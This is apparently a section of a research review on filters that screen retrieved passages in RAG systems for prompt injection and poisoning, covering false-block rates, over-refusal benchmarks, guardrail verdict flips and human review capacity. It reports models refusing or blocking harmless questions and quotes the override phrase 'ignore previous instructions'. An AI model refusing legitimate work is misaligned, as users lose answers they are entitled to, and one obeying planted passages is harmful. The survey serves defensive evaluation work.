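In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on RAG question answering and found a loss in answer quality. Their Attention-Variance Filter, or AV Filter, uses attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The filter adds up the attention that the answer's tokens place on each passage and converts the sums to shares of the total. A planted passage that controls the answer tends to have an unusually large share, which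 raises the variance of the shares. The filter keeps removing the passage with the largest share until the variance is no longer above a threshold or it has removed a fixed fraction of the set. In the main tests, the limit was 10% of ten passages, so the filter could remove only one.

On clean retrievals, the filter removed a passage from about 24% of the sets. It could remove at most one passage from each set of ten, so it discarded about 2.4% of all passages, almost the same rate as Bhowmik's reranker. It affected a larger share of questions than the reranker's 14.9% because no question could lose more than one passage.

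Choudhary and colleagues' filter produced frequent false blocks because of how they set the threshold. They measured the variance on clean retrievals and set the threshold at the mean plus one standard deviation, which clean sets will regularly exceed. They argue that missing a planted passage is worse than losing one good passage out of ten.

They report an average loss of clean accuracy of 4–6%. Individual losses vary a good deal and don't consistently rise with the share of sets affected. With the version of the filter that counts every token, Mistral-7B lost 5 points on multiple-choice news questions, where the filter removed passages from only 11% of sets, and 4 points on Natural Questions, where it removed passages from 36%. If the removals alone caused the first loss, nearly half the affected questions must have gone from right to wrong. That seems high. The filter also reorders the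 passages for every question, which may explain part of the loss. Each test had only 100 questions, so chance could also account for some of it.

The choice of tokens mattered more in some tests than on average. On passages from Wikipedia, counting every token left Mistral's clean accuracy unchanged, but counting only the five tokens with the most attention in each passage reduced accuracy from 51% to 40% on HotpotQA and from 59% to 43% on Natural Questions.

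### Blocking more clean questions than poisoned ones

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, measured a more drastic false block, in which the system declines the whole question. They tested up to 50 questions from each of five public datasets, using attacks designed to survive the usual document processing. TrustRAG, the filter that clusters passages and resolves conflicts between them, blocked an average of 27% of clean questions and 12% of poisoned ones. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims to verify, it blocked 46% of clean questions and 6% of poisoned ones. FiQA, a set of finance questions, was the only dataset where it blocked more poisoned questions than clean ones (18% against 14%).

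These blocks only reduced the attack success rate from 27.5% of questions without a defense to 26.0%. Yu and colleagues think TrustRAG's scoring penalizes unusual but legitimate statements and lets well-written poisoned passages through. Dahal and Xiong found that their adaptation of TrustRAG greatly reduced endorsements of the attacker's answer, so Yu and colleagues' results alone are not enough to dismiss it. The two studies used different attacks and implementations, and Yu and colleagues were testing TrustRAG as a competitor to their own system.

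That system, Cordon-MAS, keeps the retrieved text away from the model that writes the answer. One model turns the passages into short factual claims, a checking step rejects risky claims, another checks whether enough evidence remains, and the last model writes from the surviving claims. Attack success fell to 2.1%, but the system declined to answer 40% of clean questions. The rate was highest on HotpotQA, at 60%, because the system extracts claims from each document separately and many HotpotQA questions need facts from two documents.

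Yu and colleagues stress that a refused question is never answered wrongly, and that the answers Cordon-MAS does give are more often correct. They scored correctness on three of the datasets. Multiplying it by the share of questions answered gives clean accuracy with refusals counted as wrong:

| | No defense | Cordon-MAS |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 46% | 64% |
| MS MARCO | 67% | 64% |
| Natural Questions | 66% | 39% |

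The paper's overall estimates differ little, at about 53% without a defense and 49% with Cordon-MAS, because they average a large gain on one dataset with a large loss on another. A system answering questions like those in Natural Questions would lose about four in ten of its correct answers with Cordon-MAS.

The prompts strongly affected these figures. An earlier version of Cordon-MAS answered only 4–14% of clean questions. Yu and colleagues raised the average to 60% by giving the question to the extraction step, relaxing the evidence check and telling the last model to rely on the check's result.

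### Security manuals and other hard cases

An average false-block rate can also hide a group of documents that a filter blocks constantly. A manual on prompt injection has to quote phrases like "ignore previous instructions", so a filter that reacts to those phrases will block the manual. The people most likely to ask about prompt injection then get the worst answers.

Shire and Kim tested detectors on this kind of text, but in users' prompts rather than retrieved passages. They used 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks. They took 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions, choosing subjects like security or system prompts, and wrote the other 600 themselves, including security lessons, analyses of attacks and technical documentation. Two people judged whether 200 of the prompts were harmless and agreed on 199, so mislabeled attacks can't explain much of the result.

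Their best detector, a fine-tuned version of the DeBERTa language model, performed very well on ordinary test data. It blocked only 1.2% of harmless prompts and had an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, of 0.988. But it blocked 31% of the harder harmless prompts from public collections and 48% of those the researchers had written.

Changing the threshold would not solve this. Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds on three detectors and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while blocking 10% or less of the hard public prompts. The lowest average block rate they could reach was 22.6%. In the one training run whose scores they examined, DeBERTa gave 32% of the hard prompts an attack probability of at least 0.9 and few prompts a middling score, so few of the mistakes were borderline. Adding similar harmless examples to the training data nearly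 eliminated false blocks on the researchers' own prompts, but many remained on the public ones.

A simple list of patterns caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 22.9% of the hard harmless prompts. This suggests that security vocabulary can cause false flags even when the filter is not a trained detector. A basic word-frequency detector blocked 25% of harmless prompts drawn from European Court of Human Rights cases but no harmless medical prompts.

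These rates come from prompts chosen to be difficult, so they don't predict how much ordinary traffic a filter would block. If 1% of a collection were similar text and the DeBERTa rates carried over to passages, the overall false-block rate would be about 1.5%, barely above the ordinary figure. But a question about prompt injection might retrieve ten of these passages. If the filter had a 31% chance of wrongly blocking each one, independently of the others, it would block at least one about 98% of the time.

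### False positives in frontier models

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more capable models are better at telling a quoted attack from a real one. It used web pages that a browser agent might read, a task related to screening retrieved documents. The test set has 9,175 pairs of pages that differ only in whether an injected instruction is present, and most of the injections were found on real websites. Each pair comes in several formats, including HTML, plain text with simple Markdown formatting, and the accessibility tree that screen readers use. The table gives the share of clean pages that each detector flagged.

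| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4% | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, answered pages only | 6.5% | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, refusals counted as flags | 23.6% | 20.4% | 23.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.3% | 15.1% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.0% | 21.2% | 19.1% |

Among the frontier models, those with fewer false positives generally missed more attacks. GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the attacks in HTML pages and Opus 5.5 about 80%, as calculated from the published scores. Fable 5.1 declined to classify 25–30% of the pages, and its false-positive rate depends mostly on how one counts those refusals. A live system would need a default action for refusals, and if it blocks the page, the relevant rate is the higher one, which counts refusals as blocks.

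BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model that Chen and colleagues trained on similar pairs, did best overall and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models. It had an advantage because its training and test pages came from the same process. Its false-positive rate was more than five times as high for Markdown as for HTML versions of the same content. RAG systems usually convert documents to plain text before indexing them, so a false-positive rate measured on the original format may be too low.

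If errors were independent, a filter with GPT-6 Astra's false-block rate on HTML would discard at least one of ten clean retrieved pages 79% of the time. At BrowseSafe-Guard's rate, it would do so 13% of the time. Both figures may be too high for an ordinary document collection, because the clean pages tested were copies of pages where somebody had placed an injection, and such pages may contain more instructions than most.

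False blocks can prevent an agent from completing many legitimate tasks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and online banking. It reports benign utility, the share of users' tasks that an agent completes when there is no attack. A separate detector reduced attack success to 8%, but Bhowmik points out that its false positives also cut GPT-4o's benign utility from 69.0% to 41.5%, a loss of about two fifths. Some tasks took up to 18 tool calls, and one false block can be enough to fail a task.

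### When one passage decides the answer

A false block does no harm if another passage that gets through contains the same information. Suppose a filter discards 2.2% of legitimate passages, each independently of the others. If the answer appears in one passage, the filter removes it 2.2% of the time. If it appears in two, the filter removes both 0.05% of the time. If a question needs two facts, each from its own passage, the filter removes at least one of them 4.4% of the time.

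This helps explain why Bhowmik's reranker could remove memories from 14.9% of questions with so little visible effect. Almost half of the unjustified drops in the audit were of memories unrelated to the question, and losing a relevant one rarely changed the answer. Losing a passage also matters less in question sets based on Google Search or Wikipedia, because popular facts appear on many pages.

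The calculation assumes, though, that a filter is no more likely to discard the decisive passage than any other. For some filters the opposite is true. Cordon-MAS calculates the risk of each claim as

R = I × (1 − S)

where I is the claim's influence on the answer and S is the share of claims about the same subject, from other documents, that agree with it. The system rejects a claim if R is above 0.65. Suppose only one exhibit in the rate case states the return on equity that the power company asked for. The claim has no support elsewhere, so S is 0, and if its influence is 0.8, the system rejects it. If half of the related claims agreed with it, R would be 0.4 and it would pass. A lone planted passage and a lone governing document look the same to this formula.

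The AV Filter has the same weakness, as Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that at least two legitimate passages support the correct answer. When very few do, those passages may receive so much attention that the filter removes them.

This assumption often fails for regulations, contracts and court orders, because one current document overrides everything else on the subject. The genuine 2026 building amendment in He's experiment was one such document. A filter that discarded it would look nearly perfect on a per-passage count, but most of the answers that depended on it would be wrong. The older regulations would still be in the collection, so users might get a superseded figure with no sign that a newer one exists.

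## When does filtering make the system refuse legitimate questions?

If a filter removes one good passage, the system can often still answer from the others, but a refusal leaves the user without an answer. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful, defines over-refusal in the usual way, as a model declining to help even though a safe and plausible answer is possible. For example, a model should answer a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

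In RAG, an innocuous question can go unanswered because of the documents retrieved for it. Suppose the analyst asks how much the power company plans to spend on protecting its substations, and the exhibit that gives the figure also describes how a gunman disabled a transformer. A filter that reads the question together with the exhibit may block the question. If it doesn't, the model may decline to answer because of the description. Or an earlier filter may discard the exhibit, so that the model correctly reports that it found no figure. The analyst gets no answer in any of these cases, but the operator has to fix a different component in each. Asking the question again with the filter off will usually show whether the filter was responsible.

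*COVER* (Sullutrone, Vigliermo and colleagues, 2025) calls this context-driven over-refusal and distinguishes two mistakes behind it. A model may mistake a harmless document, such as instructions for making a prop knife, for a dangerous one. Or the document does contain something grim, such as a historical account of violence, and the model misjudges why the user wants to work with it. Better detection of harmful passages would help with the first mistake but not the second.

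### Declining to answer and lacking the answer

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) label responses as safety refusals, refusals for insufficient information, or other, whereas many evaluations count every non-answer as a refusal. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic without the answer, and with random harmless articles.

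Refusals for insufficient information generally increased with the on-topic articles and increased further with the random ones. In one case, the model Phi-4 received a question about a method of causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, it refused because the request was harmful. With articles about gardening, it replied that they contained nothing on the subject. The second reply doesn't show that the model would have withheld the answer if the articles had contained one.

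Because all the questions were harmful, these results don't measure over-refusal, but the same labels would work equally well for legitimate questions. A language model assigned the labels, and two people checked 100 of them. One person agreed with the model in 84% of cases and the other in 85%, and they agreed with each other in 92%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.71 and 0.73 between the model and each person, and 0.86 between the two people. In almost all the disputed cases, the model had labeled a response a refusal and people thought it wasn't one. Typically, the response began with an apology for not having access to specific documents, then answered the question. A model used this way probably overcounts refusals, which would make the measured share of answered questions somewhat too low.

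The labels also describe what a response says, not what caused it. When the answer check in He's work withheld an answer, it told users to consult the original text, which sounds as if the information was missing. Studies also define "refusal" differently. *HopRefusalBench* (2026), a test of search agents, uses the word for honest non-answers and expressly excludes safety refusals, so its rates are not comparable with those of over-refusal studies.

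Models also make mistakes about whether the documents contain an answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that the leading models it tested had answered correctly and introduced flaws into the question or its source text. Some flaws made an answer impossible, while others were slight enough that a competent model should still have answered. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable questions, but it wrongly declined more than 60% of the answerable ones. Claude 4 Sonnet declined for the right reason 73.0% of the time with a single document and 36.1% of the time with several. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Ordinary questions would probably produce fewer wrong refusals, because the answerable questions in this test were deliberately awkward.

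*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* reports that when all the retrieved documents are irrelevant, models tend to refuse questions they could have answered correctly. A filter that discards the relevant passages and keeps the rest would put a model in the same position.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents with a search tool that could decline to return results and explain why. For two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5, the explanation raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 243% and cut made-up answers by 84%, with no loss of accuracy on answerable questions. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, answered from memory instead. With models like these two, a filter could block every passage without lowering the share of questions answered, and the analyst might receive an outdated figure that no retrieved document supports.

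### Harmless questions with harmful passages

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, measured how models react when harmful text accompanies a harmless question. One of their examples combines a question about evaluating chest pain with two ordinary medical passages and a text about a fake medical certificate for euthanasia. A language model judged whether each response was a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate (ORR) is

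ORR = (1 / |D|) × Σ y(p, r)

where D is the set of prompts with a harmless question, and y is 1 if the response r to prompt p is a direct or indirect refusal and 0 if it is not. The content of the passages plays no part in the formula, so a refusal counts as a mistake even when every passage is harmful.

The RagRefuse benchmark has 2,970 prompts, 495 of them for testing. It covers medical, chemical, legal, financial, cybersecurity and other subjects. Each question comes with three, five or seven passages, in 15 arrangements ranging from all harmless to all harmful.

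Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Harmless passages had little effect on Llama, but one harmful passage among three could double its refusal rate. Going from three passages to seven in the same pattern increased refusals by about 20–25%. Llama refused chemical questions most often, then medical and legal ones, while cybersecurity was among the least affected subjects. Qwen's few refusals were mostly on financial questions. Maskey and colleagues explain Qwen's low rate by calling it a reasoning model, but Qwen1.5-7B is an ordinary chat model.

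Most of the test prompts contained harmful text by design, so the 53.4% is not a forecast for a working system. It may also include some cases where the model did not answer because the passages lacked the information. The model was instructed to use only the supplied passages, and if they were all harmful, they might well have contained nothing about chest pain. The judge had no label for missing information.

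The refusal rates of 53.4% and 4.7% also don't match the paper's count of 263 harmless test questions, since no whole number of refusals out of 263 gives either figure. Both figures fit 232, the paper's count of *harmful* test questions. The researchers may have swapped the two counts or set some harmless questions aside. If they calculated the rates on the harmful questions by mistake, the figures would not measure over-refusal.

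Maskey and colleagues also tried to reduce these refusals by shifting the model's internal state toward the states it has when it answers harmless questions. This lowered Llama's rate to 4.3% and Qwen's to zero. However, they chose the settings using part of the test set. They also don't report how often the models refused harmful questions after the change, and a model that refused nothing would score just as well on the harmless ones.

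Both models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on 2026 models. Sullutrone and colleagues tested 13 models, none of them recent, on English translations of Hadith and Talmud texts, which scholars study for ordinary reasons but which mention warfare and other sensitive subjects. Question answering was fairly robust, especially in the newer of these models. Translation and metadata extraction were much worse, with refusal rates of up to 100%. *SafeConstellations* (2026) also found that models refuse harmless tasks like translation when the text they receive is harmful. A RAG system that translates or summarizes its sources therefore needs a separate test for each task.

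Sullutrone and colleagues generated five responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as refused if any of the five was a refusal. This rule can give a higher refusal rate than a user who asks once would see. For example, if a model refuses 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, the rule gives a rate of 41%.

They also found that refusal rates tended to fall as the number of passages grew, whereas Maskey and colleagues found the reverse. The likely reason is that Maskey and colleagues added harmful passages along with harmless ones, while most of the extra passages from the religious texts were probably harmless and diluted the effect of the harmful ones. But retrieving more passages also exposes more questions to passages that a safety classifier flags. Across the two collections, 131 questions were exposed when the system fetched one passage per question, compared with 3,994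 when it fetched twenty. The refusal rate among exposed questions would have to fall more than thirtyfold to keep total refusals from rising.

### Harmless documents and the filter's verdict

Many operators use a separate language model, often called a guardrail, to label questions and answers as safe or unsafe. It may receive the question alone or the full prompt with the retrieved documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding harmless documents changes the guardrail's label, using three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models prompted to act as guardrails.

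She et al. collected 6,795 harmful questions and retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each. They ran every guardrail on each question with and without the passages. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the two verdicts differ. Calculating it doesn't require correct labels, but it doesn't show whether the verdicts improved, so they also counted how many flips turned a right verdict into a wrong one.

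| | Harmful questions | Safe questions |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate for verdicts on questions | 10.9% | about 14% |
| Share of those flips from right to wrong | 72% | 33% |
| Share of sampled flips on answers from right to wrong | 64% of 150 | 62% of 50 |

On harmful questions, the documents raised the average miss rate by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 did worst. Its verdict flipped on 24% of these questions, and about nine in ten of those flips were from catching the question to missing it.

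The safe questions came from OR-Bench and XSTest, which both use harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals. Most flips on these questions removed a false block. A guardrail with the average rates would drop about 94 false blocks per 1,000 questions and add about 46 new ones.

Showing the documents to a guardrail seems to make it more likely to judge any question safe. This mostly corrects mistakes on safe questions, where the only possible error is to call them unsafe, but it also makes the guardrail more likely to miss harmful ones. She et al. suggest that guardrails may associate encyclopedic text with safe content, or that they default to "safe" when extra text makes them less certain. Either way, the effect resembles loosening a threshold. An operator who tested only legitimate questions would conclude that the documents had improved the guardrail.

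She et al. had guardrails judge the same answers with and without the retrieved documents. For answers to harmful questions, an average of 8.4% of verdicts flipped. For answers to safe questions, they checked 50 flips by hand and found that 31 went from right to wrong. If most of those answers were safe, as one would expect, adding the documents mainly created false blocks. With only 50 flips checked, though, the true share of right-to-wrong flips could be as low as half.

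A single document caused most of the flips in the guardrails' verdicts, and using ten added few more, so prompt length alone does not explain them. Random documents and documents from a different retriever also changed verdicts. Asking the larger GPT-oss model to reason harder lowered its flip rate by only about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 points on answers. The smaller model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five guardrails it increased the share of question flips that went from right to wrong.

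An operator can keep retrieved passages from affecting the guardrail's check of a question by giving it only the question. A different filter then has to screen the passages for harmful content.

### Why a chatbot's refusal rate does not carry over

A filter's published false-positive rate may come from tests on a chatbot without retrieval. The same filter receives different input in RAG, even if it checks only the question and the answer, because retrieval changes the answers.

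Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, applied Llama Guard 3 to the answers eight models gave with and without web pages. The false-positive rate was 7–9% without retrieval, 14–18% when the page's text was already in the prompt, and 21–25% when the model fetched the page as an agent. Only the retrieval setup changed, not the filter or the requests, so the roughly threefold increase must have come from differences in the answers. All the requests were harmful, and the paper does not define its false-positive rate, so these figures don't show how many legitimate questions a RAG system would refuse.

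The model's own refusals are equally hard to predict. Models in the Qwen1.5 series refused more than 40% of OR-Bench prompts, according to *SafeSearch* (2025), yet Qwen1.5-7B refused only 4.7% of the harmless questions in RagRefuse. OR-Bench prompts resemble harmful requests, while RagRefuse pairs ordinary questions with passages containing harmful text. A model can be sensitive to harmful-looking questions without being sensitive to harmful passages. Training also affects how often a model refuses. *SafeSearch* describes a search agent built on Qwen2.5-7B that refused fewer than 15% of 300 OR-Bench prompts, while another version refused more than twice as many.

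The operator's instructions can also change how often the system refuses legitimate questions. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), which did not involve retrieval, small models refused more harmless prompts when the instructions set a criminal-law context, and claims of legal authority could increase refusals further. But Sullutrone and colleagues found that stricter safety instructions did not necessarily increase refusals. Neither result reliably predicts the effect of a legal department's system prompt.

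A high refusal rate is not a sign of good containment. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models without retrieval and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones.

Finally, the rate depends on the document collection. Let e be the share of legitimate questions that retrieve at least one passage likely to provoke a refusal, r₁ the refusal rate for those questions and r₀ the rate for the rest. Then

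over-refusal rate = e × r₁ + (1 − e) × r₀

Suppose a system refuses half of the exposed questions and 0.5% of the others. If 2% of questions are exposed, as might happen with product manuals, it refuses 1.5% of legitimate questions overall. If 40% are exposed, as might happen with police reports, it refuses about 20%. A test without retrieval would give 0.5% for both collections.

*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that planted text can also make models, including ones as recent as GPT-5.2, refuse legitimate questions, so false blocks are an availability risk as well as a nuisance.

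## How much work does a filter send to people, and can they do it?

When a filter's score is neither clearly high nor low, the system can refer the case to a person instead of refusing to answer. This helps only if the reviewer judges the case correctly and has time to do so before the user gives up. Few filter evaluations check whether this happens.

### Measuring the load

The referral rate is the share of all cases that a filter sends to people, and the precision of the review queue is the share of those referred cases that are harmful. Like the precision of blocks, this precision falls when attacks are rare. Suppose a filter refers 95% of harmful items and 2% of legitimate ones. If half the items in a test are harmful, 98% of the queue is harmful. If only one item in a thousand is harmful, that share drops to about 4.5%. Reviewers then see about 20 legitimate cases for each attack, and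 their workload depends almost entirely on the share of legitimate items the filter refers.

Three more quantities matter: the time a reviewer spends on each case, the delay between referral and decision, and how often reviewers approve harmful cases or reject legitimate ones. In question answering, a long delay amounts to a refusal. The workload also depends on what counts as a case. If fifty questions retrieve the same suspicious passage, reviewers may get one case or fifty, depending on whether the system stores their first verdict.

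Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured both how long people took to review actions and how often they made mistakes, though for AI agents rather than RAG. Eighty volunteers approved or denied actions that an agent proposed, such as sending a file to an auditor. Each made 12 decisions, and half the actions broke the user's instructions. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information.

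| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing reviewers the full log instead of the short description cut unsafe approvals by about two fifths but more than doubled the time per case. The further gain from stating the combined effect is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. They might do worse in practice, where they would seldom see an attack and have less reason to expect one.

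Reviewers of retrieved passages would probably need context too. A planted passage giving the power company's requested return as 12% looks as plausible as a real one giving 10%. A reviewer can only tell them apart by checking the source, which takes time.

### 11.70% or 1.51%

A filter that refers cases to people has three possible outputs, but a false-positive rate allows for only two, so evaluators have to decide whether a referral counts as a positive. Published evaluations often leave this choice unstated. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) show how much it matters in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, where they audit every decision of CASCADE, a filter they built. CASCADE screens the text that passes between a language model and its external tools, which is a different task from screening retrieved passages. It combines rules with a comparison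 to known examples, then allows, refers or denies each request.

In one run on 5,000 test records, CASCADE referred 68.5% of the records to a person and denied only 51 outright. If referrals count as positives, its catch rate was 94.77% and its false-positive rate was 11.70%. If only denials count, the catch rate falls to 0.80% and the false-positive rate to 1.51%.

The 1.51% isn't a good measure of the detector either. All 23 wrongful denials behind it came from a check that the designers meant for tool outputs but that ran on the beginning of each input. The check reacted mostly to words like "password", and one request it denied was a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

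### The same filter on mostly legitimate traffic

Almost 70% of the test records were malicious, so the 68.5% referral rate is a poor guide to reviewers' workload on an ordinary day. The audit reports results separately for legitimate and malicious records, so the workload can be recalculated for a different mix. CASCADE referred 155 of the 1,521 legitimate records (10.2%) and 3,269 of the 3,479 malicious ones (94.0%).

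The audit also tested a version in which Llama 3, a language model running on the same machine, ran a second check on about half of the referred records. This cut the queue from 68.5% to 38.6% of the records but raised the share of legitimate records denied from 1.51% to 4.73%. The table applies the rates for both versions to 10,000 requests, 1% of them malicious.

| Per 10,000 requests | Without the local model | With the local model |
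|---|---|---|
| Referred to people | 1,103 | 742 |
| Malicious requests among those referred | 94 | 52 |
| Legitimate requests denied | 150 | 469 |
| Malicious requests denied | 1 | 42 |

With 1% malicious traffic, the referral rate without the local model drops to 11%, which is far more manageable, but queue precision drops from 95% to 8.5%. The local model also looks much worse than in the test, where 97% of the cases it took off the queue were malicious. Here it takes 361 cases off the queue, and 319 of them are legitimate requests that it denies.

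These estimates assume that the rates carry over to other text, which is doubtful because of how the test set was built. About two thirds of the records were texts inside one of five fixed wrappers, and each wrapper was used only for malicious texts or only for legitimate ones. CASCADE flagged 21.2% of the legitimate texts when they stood alone and 3.2% of the same texts when they were wrapped. The referral rate for legitimate records without a wrapper was somewhere between 17% and 20%, so the review queue for plain text could be almost twice as long as the table shows.

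### When there are more cases than reviewers

Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, gives a simple formula for the effect of limited capacity. If reviewers check a random sample of the cases, the share of harmful cases they stop is

d = ρ × min(1, B/V)

where ρ is the share of harmful cases a reviewer recognizes, B the number of reviews available per day and V the number of cases per day. Up to B cases, containment depends only on the reviewer's skill. Beyond that, it falls in proportion as the number of cases grows.

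In Srivastava's invented example, a company can review 600 payments a day, and its reviewers recognize 85% of the unsafe ones they see. During a pilot with 300 payments a day, they can review every payment, so they stop 85% of the unsafe ones. At the planned volume of 1,644 a day, they stop 0.85 × 600/1,644, or 31%. The company's limit on losses requires stopping 75%, which would take 1,451 reviews a day. A pilot can therefore succeed without showing whether the full system will.

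For a filter, V is the length of the review queue, and d has to be multiplied by the share of harmful items that reach the queue. At 10,000 requests a day, CASCADE without the local model would send 1,103 cases to review. If reviewers perform like Hossain and colleagues' participants with the full log, who took a median of 38.6 seconds per case, one person reviewing for six hours a day can check about 560 of them. If the rest pass unchecked, the system stops about 33 of the day's 100 attacks, although the filter flagged 95. A second reviewer would raise this to about 64. A third would add nothing, because two can review every case and the flagged attacks that still get through are the reviewers' mistakes. The two reviewers would also reject about 126 legitimate requests a day. This estimate is rough because it combines two different tasks and uses the median review time, which is probably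 shorter than the average.

The system can also block the cases reviewers don't have time for. With one reviewer, this would stop more attacks but refuse about 500 legitimate requests a day. If every case must wait for a person, the backlog grows by V − B, here 543 cases a day, and a case that arrives after five days waits almost five more days.

Waiting times become long even before the queue exceeds capacity. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) apply a standard result for queues with random arrivals. Treating the reviewers as a single server, the average wait is

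wait = u / (1 − u) × (1 + c²) / 2 × s

where u is the share of reviewing capacity in use, s the average time per case, and c² the variance of that time divided by the square of its average. Suppose cases take two minutes on average and c² is 1. The average wait is 2 minutes when reviewers are busy half the time, 18 minutes at 90% and 38 minutes at 95%. If a few very long cases raise c² to 3, all these waits double. A team sized to be busy all day would thus be too slow for users waiting for an answer.

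A measure of detection can also take reviewers' capacity into account. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated the security alerts of a large technology company and reported the share of attacks found within a limit of ten false alarms a day. Simple signature rules found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day, and within a limit of 100 they found only 1%. The best method found 71% within the limit of ten. When the simulated company grew tenfold, the share that one method found within the limit fell from 62% to 32%. An evaluation of a RAG filter could report the same kind of figure, with the limit set to the number of false referrals the operator's staff can handle.

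### Choosing which cases to check

Reviewers with too little time do better if they check the riskiest cases instead of a random sample, but how much better depends on the score used to rank the cases. In *RAGScope*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on RAG answers, though they looked for claims the documents did not support, not for attacks. Their score combines simple measures, such as how many of the answer's words and numbers appear in the retrieved text, and takes about 6 milliseconds per answer on an ordinary processor.

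Across 2,700 answers from three tasks, 34.9% contained unsupported content. Among the 10% with the highest risk scores, 74.8% did, so a reviewer checking these would find about twice as many problems as in a random sample of the same size. However, this top 10% included only about 21% of all the answers with unsupported content. Of the half with the lowest scores, which a system might accept without review, 14.1% contained unsupported content.

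The pooled precision partly reflects differences between the tasks. Unsupported content was more common when models turned data tables into text (64.3% of answers) than when they answered questions (17.8%). For question answering alone, the precision of the top 10% was 46.7% (95% interval 33% to 60%), so a reviewer would spend about half their time on answers that were fine.

The ranking can also fail completely on new material. On another collection of 14,900 examples from six sources, a simpler version of the score had an AUROC of 0.879 when it was trained on examples from every source. When it was trained on five sources and tested on the sixth, its AUROC averaged 0.466, slightly worse than chance. With 50 labeled examples from the new source alone, it reached 0.665. An organization that adds a new type of document should expect to label some examples before it can trust the order of its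 review queue.

Someone also has to decide how far down the ranking to check. Bartolucci and Vivo model reviewers who see signs of risk in a piece of AI-generated work and decide whether to examine it. The best policy in their model is to check only the work whose probability of error exceeds

π* = θ / (κ × K)

where θ is the cost of delaying everything else in the queue, κ measures how quickly checking reduces the remaining risk, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. A congested queue raises θ, and so raises the threshold.

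In the worked example, risky items become more common, and the threshold for checking an item rises from about an 11% chance of error to 33%. Reviewers therefore check an item with a 20% chance of error before the change but not after it, and they spend almost three quarters less time on one with a 50% chance. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows that reviewers may check less when more of the work is risky, even if they never tire or become careless.

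### A simulated reviewer who tires

If reviewers do tire, referring more cases can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, such as deleting files or deploying software, which Turan had labeled by hand. A language model gave each action a risk score, and the simulation referred every action above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was

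reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of cases reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 cases. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per case until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest referral rate | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Dangerous actions missed when everything is referred |
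|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring everything was worse than the optimum in all three cases. The harmless cases used up attention that the reviewer needed for dangerous ones.

Turan assumed this fatigue curve and points out that the result follows directly from it. No human reviewers took part. The rates of 64% and 72% are not targets for other systems either, because 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous. In mostly legitimate traffic, nearly every referral would use reviewers' attention on a harmless case, so the safest referral rate would probably be much lower.

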